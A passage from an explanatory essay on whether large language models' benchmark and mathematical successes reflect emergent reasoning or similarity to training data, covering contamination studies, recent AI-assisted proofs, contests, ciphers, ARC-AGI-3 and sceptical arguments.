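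In defence of the study, on which Tayyar Madabushi also worked, Bonial and colleagues similarly argue that showing emergent reasoning in an instruction-tuned model requires checking whether the tasks it was trained on overlap with those in the test. A follow-up, *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025), compared instruction-tuned models with their base versions and found that the two versions' performance was correlated. It concludes that larger models are better at drawing on their pretraining data, and that this explains the results without any emergent reasoning.

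Even if this is right, it does not remove emergence as Wei and colleagues use the term, and their original evidence came from few-shot prompts. Lu and colleagues say that in-context learning grows stronger with scale, and that performance jumps once it is strong enough for a particular task. Someone forecasting a larger model's abilities would still need to know when that will happen.

### Comparing training data with the test

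Rogers and Luccioni, in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2024), set a stricter condition for calling an ability emergent. They found that researchers use "emergent" in several incompatible ways, including for abilities that a model learned from its training data and for those it did not. They object to the definition based on model size because a larger model has more capacity to learn from the same data. If a small and a large model both trained on text similar to the test, the large one should do better, and calling that result emergent adds no information.

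Under the definition Rogers and Luccioni consider most interesting, an ability is emergent only if the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned it. To show that an ability is emergent in this sense, researchers would have to compare the training data with the test. Outsiders cannot do that when the data is secret, and Rogers and Luccioni found no adequate method even when it is open. They concluded that there was no evidence of this kind of emergence.

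A newly written test does not solve the problem, because its questions may closely resemble older ones. Rogers and Luccioni cite a study of three popular question-answering benchmarks, which found that about 30% of the test questions had near-duplicates in the same benchmark's training set. If near-duplicates turn up within one small dataset, they can easily turn up in training data drawn from a large part of the web.

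Spiesberger and colleagues' search of Olmo 3's data partly supplies the missing method, since it can find tasks that match in meaning. But nobody can search trillions of tokens for everything that might have helped a model, and nearly every ability draws on something in its training. The condition is therefore too strict as a test of whether an ability is new, but it is a sensible rule for anyone who attributes a jump to scale. At a minimum, they should show that the data did not change along with model size.

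Training data can also create a real threshold. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies made up less than a critical share of the mixture, models memorized almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that share, the models began to learn the biographies. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy. Some small models may therefore lack the facts, in which case practice with the format would not help.

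### Larger models and other tasks

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the shift on only two older benchmarks. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and the forecasts by Snell and colleagues could be checked only for models with up to 13 billion. Neither study shows whether fine-tuning would have the same effect on abilities that first appear in much larger models.

A broader survey of models is compatible with the shift but does not confirm it. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed more than 5,000 entries from Hugging Face's leaderboards and found no sharp jump in scores with model size on any of 12 benchmarks. Many of those models had been tuned to different degrees after pretraining. If every model family jumped, but at a different size, the average score would still rise gradually.

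Less is known about abilities that models gain through reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel compared tuned models with their base versions, but they did not test whether tuning shifts the point at which abilities emerge. Their method rewards agreement between answers, so it is poorly suited to programming, where two correct solutions can look different. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one task may do less for tool-using agents, which have to combine many skills.

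Within these limits, the shift offers a way to look for dangerous abilities early. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that, for safety, it may be better to study how fine-tuned models improve with scale than to wait for general-purpose models to succeed. An evaluator could train small models on a worrying task and see at what size they begin to succeed. This requires suitable training data and works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

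## Which results cannot be explained by similar training data?

A model can't have memorized the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved, or the answers to contest questions written after the model's training ended. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems proved such theorems and succeeded in such contests. These results are strong evidence that the abilities exist. They are only partial evidence that the abilities are as broad as words like "reasoning" suggest, and hardly any evidence that they appeared suddenly as models grew.

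### When is a problem really unsolved?

A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Live in the Future (2026), Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of Erdős problems, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Finding them is useful, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 could have produced the proofs.

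Unpublished work raises a similar doubt, because ideas can reach a company through drafts, conversations or a chatbot's users before they appear in print. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce a singularity, where part of the fluid begins to flow infinitely fast. The Next Web reports that the effort took about 10,000 AI agents and 88 hours. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had announced related results 12 hours earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the subsequent dispute over outsiders' unpublished research. OpenAI denies Buckmaster's account of how its work began.

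The assumption that no solution was available is safest when there is no sign that anyone was close to one, or when independent teams reached the same result.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 meets the second condition. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula joins conditions with "and", and each condition joins three variables or their negations with "or". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis, from 1999, states that every algorithm still needs exponential time, 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

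Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

2^O(n × log log n / √log n).

The table shows this exponent as a share of n, assuming the constant hidden in the O is 1 and logarithms are base 2.

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 66% |
| 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 13% |
| 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 2% |

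The share eventually falls below any fixed c, which contradicts the hypothesis. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis in many other results, so the literature in a model's training data, if it was evidence either way, was evidence against the existence of such an algorithm.

Anthropic published its own refutation shortly after OpenAI did. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the model cannot have learned it from OpenAI's paper. Both companies' models may have relied on the same earlier techniques, but those techniques were available to every researcher in the field.

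The result is a theorem and does not make logic problems easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the paper's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it through a random model in which each whole number x above 1 has a probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to n differs from the model's prediction by little more than √n. For example, the model predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and there are 78,498. The difference of about 130 is well below √n,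 which is 1,000.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026) checked it himself and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. Within a week, a team at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, and six checking programs accepted that version.

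A checker would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community compared the theorem with the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and confirmed that they matched. Most doubts about benchmark scores do not apply to such a result, including whether the test items were typical and whether the scorer gave credit for a lucky guess.

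One human attempt to prove the Riemann Hypothesis existed before Alpöge's announcement, but it is not a plausible training-data source for a complete proof. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. The draft went online only hours after the announcement, and readers soon reported problems in it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a distinct approach.

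Claude's training data did contain the mathematics behind its argument. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. An earlier result also used existing mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were known and only their application to this problem was new. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, but they had not solved either problem with the existing literature. Similar training data explains how the models knew the tools, but not how they found a combination that experts had missed.

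It is less clear how much of the Riemann proof to credit to Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. The proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. Better evidence of what models can do without an expert comes from Anthropic's work on 3-SAT and the hundreds of results OpenAI released in early October, most of which came from a single prompt.

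### Contests and ciphers

Results from new contests are a different kind of evidence, because the questions are new but closely resemble older ones. At the 2025 ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder. AFP reported in July 2026 that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

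Organizers write new problems for each olympiad and keep them secret beforehand, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the systems' results. Training on past problems is a very likely explanation, since decades of them are online with solutions, but the human contestants practised on them too. The results show that the systems can solve new olympiad problems, but not how well they would handle mathematics unlike those problems.

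Historical ciphers resemble open mathematical problems more closely. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, 2026) describes how the engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had cracked most of them with AI since mid-September. A solution is usually easy to check, because a wrong key turns a long message into nonsense. The training data is unlikely to have included the plain text of most of these messages, although a copy of some letter could have survived in an archive and been put online. General knowledge of codebreaking and of how people wrote at the time surely helped.

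### The sceptical case

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A model learns by reducing its error on a sample of past data, and theory guarantees good results on new data only if the new data come from the same distribution. People, they argue, live in surroundings that keep changing in ways no sample of the past can represent. This argument does not depend on contamination.

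Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble to illustrate non-ergodic processes, in which the average over many cases differs from what happens over time in a single case. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% per round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% per round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Landgrebe and Smith believe that human intelligence and its environment are also non-ergodic, and far more irregular than this gamble. A benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so in their view even a perfect, uncontaminated score could not show that a model would perform well when the distribution changes.

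This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as proof of general intelligence, but a weaker one for impossibility, because a model may succeed without a theoretical guarantee.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that constantly renewed tests will expose the limits of machines, which they say cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the algorithm for 3-SAT were both absent from that material. A defender of the prediction could reply that each small step in these proofs resembled steps in the training data. But then the prediction allows models to combine familiar steps into something new, and such combinations have now settled some of the hardest questions in mathematics.

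These cases do not refute Landgrebe and Smith's broader thesis. The axioms of mathematics stay fixed while someone works on a proof, and a computer can check the result, but neither is true of a conversation or a business negotiation. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that flawed benchmarks do not prove their thesis, writing that an inflated score on SWE-bench Verified does not show that the capability is absent.

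Spiesberger and colleagues warn that readers could easily mistake their work for a "debunking" of language models and become complacent about the near-term effects of AI. They say their results suggest that gains on benchmarks are confounded and therefore partly shallow, "not that they are illusory".

### How broad are these abilities?

Even within mathematics, OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, which implies that the system tried more than 3,700. None of the results brought mathematicians closer to settling whether P equals NP, the central open question of computer science.

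The solved problems may also have been easier than their reputations suggested. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard, so an easy solution can remain undiscovered. If companies search the literature for problems their models can solve, they will find many with easy solutions that people missed.

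The Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss as a lucky selection. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. However, this one case doesn't show how often a model would succeed on a typical problem of similar difficulty.

Yudkowsky thinks the methods should also work outside mathematics, on anything with a definite test of success, including improvements to AI itself. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that models that solve the hardest problems there may still struggle to plan a wedding. The two views are compatible, since nobody can check a wedding plan the way a computer checks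 a proof. The mathematical results don't show how well models do on tasks where success is hard to define, so models have to be tested on those tasks directly.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure a broader ability, adapting to unfamiliar situations. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to find out by trial and error what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

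Some of the games are hidden, so a model cannot solve them by replaying solutions it saw in training. But hidden games, like other private tests, do not prevent a model from practicing the format. A model trained on thousands of games like the public ones would learn habits that also help with the hidden ones, such as trying every control once and keeping track of what changed.

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 is meant to have its own rules. A model that can win many unfamiliar games has therefore learned a more general skill than a model trained on MuSR's murder mysteries, even if it learned that skill through practice.

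ARC Prize also verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points above its score with the standard setup. The standard setup therefore understated what the model could do with suitable software around it. But the difference shows that a score can rise a long way without any change in the model's ability to reason, and some of the rise since March could have a similar cause.

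These scores are good evidence that models can now learn the rules of unfamiliar games of this type. An evaluator could find out how much of the improvement came from practice on the format by testing the same models on interactive tasks by other designers, with different controls and displays. If a model did much worse than people on those tasks, its ARC-AGI-3 score would overstate its ability to adapt. Similar results on both would support the broader interpretation that the model can adapt to unfamiliar tasks more generally.

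### Did the abilities appear suddenly with scale?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as a surprise. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters had estimated a 10% chance that AI would solve at least one more of the Millennium problems, a famous group that includes the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year.

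But there had been partial results. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that all the relevant zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, lie exactly on a particular line. All of these zeros are known to lie less than 1/2 from the line. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, AI had also proved that none of them is more than 3/8 from the line, and the full proof followed in November.

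These results show that the models were already producing new results on closely related questions. They do not measure progress evenly, because a proof about two thirds of the zeros may use quite different ideas from a proof about all of them. A proof with a single gap earns no credit, so gradual improvement could have turned failure in August into success in November.

There is also little reason to credit scale alone. Between the two attempts, the model may have changed, and Alpöge contributed months of expert guidance. The Navier–Stokes proof used thousands of agents at once, which adds computation at inference rather than in pretraining. The models that scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March differ from the November models in training data and methods, and possibly in size. Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability also suggests that pretraining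 compute was not the main cause.

To show that such an ability emerges with scale, a laboratory would have to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same methods. It would then have to give each model the same open problems and the same number of attempts, without expert help, and count partial results as well as complete proofs.
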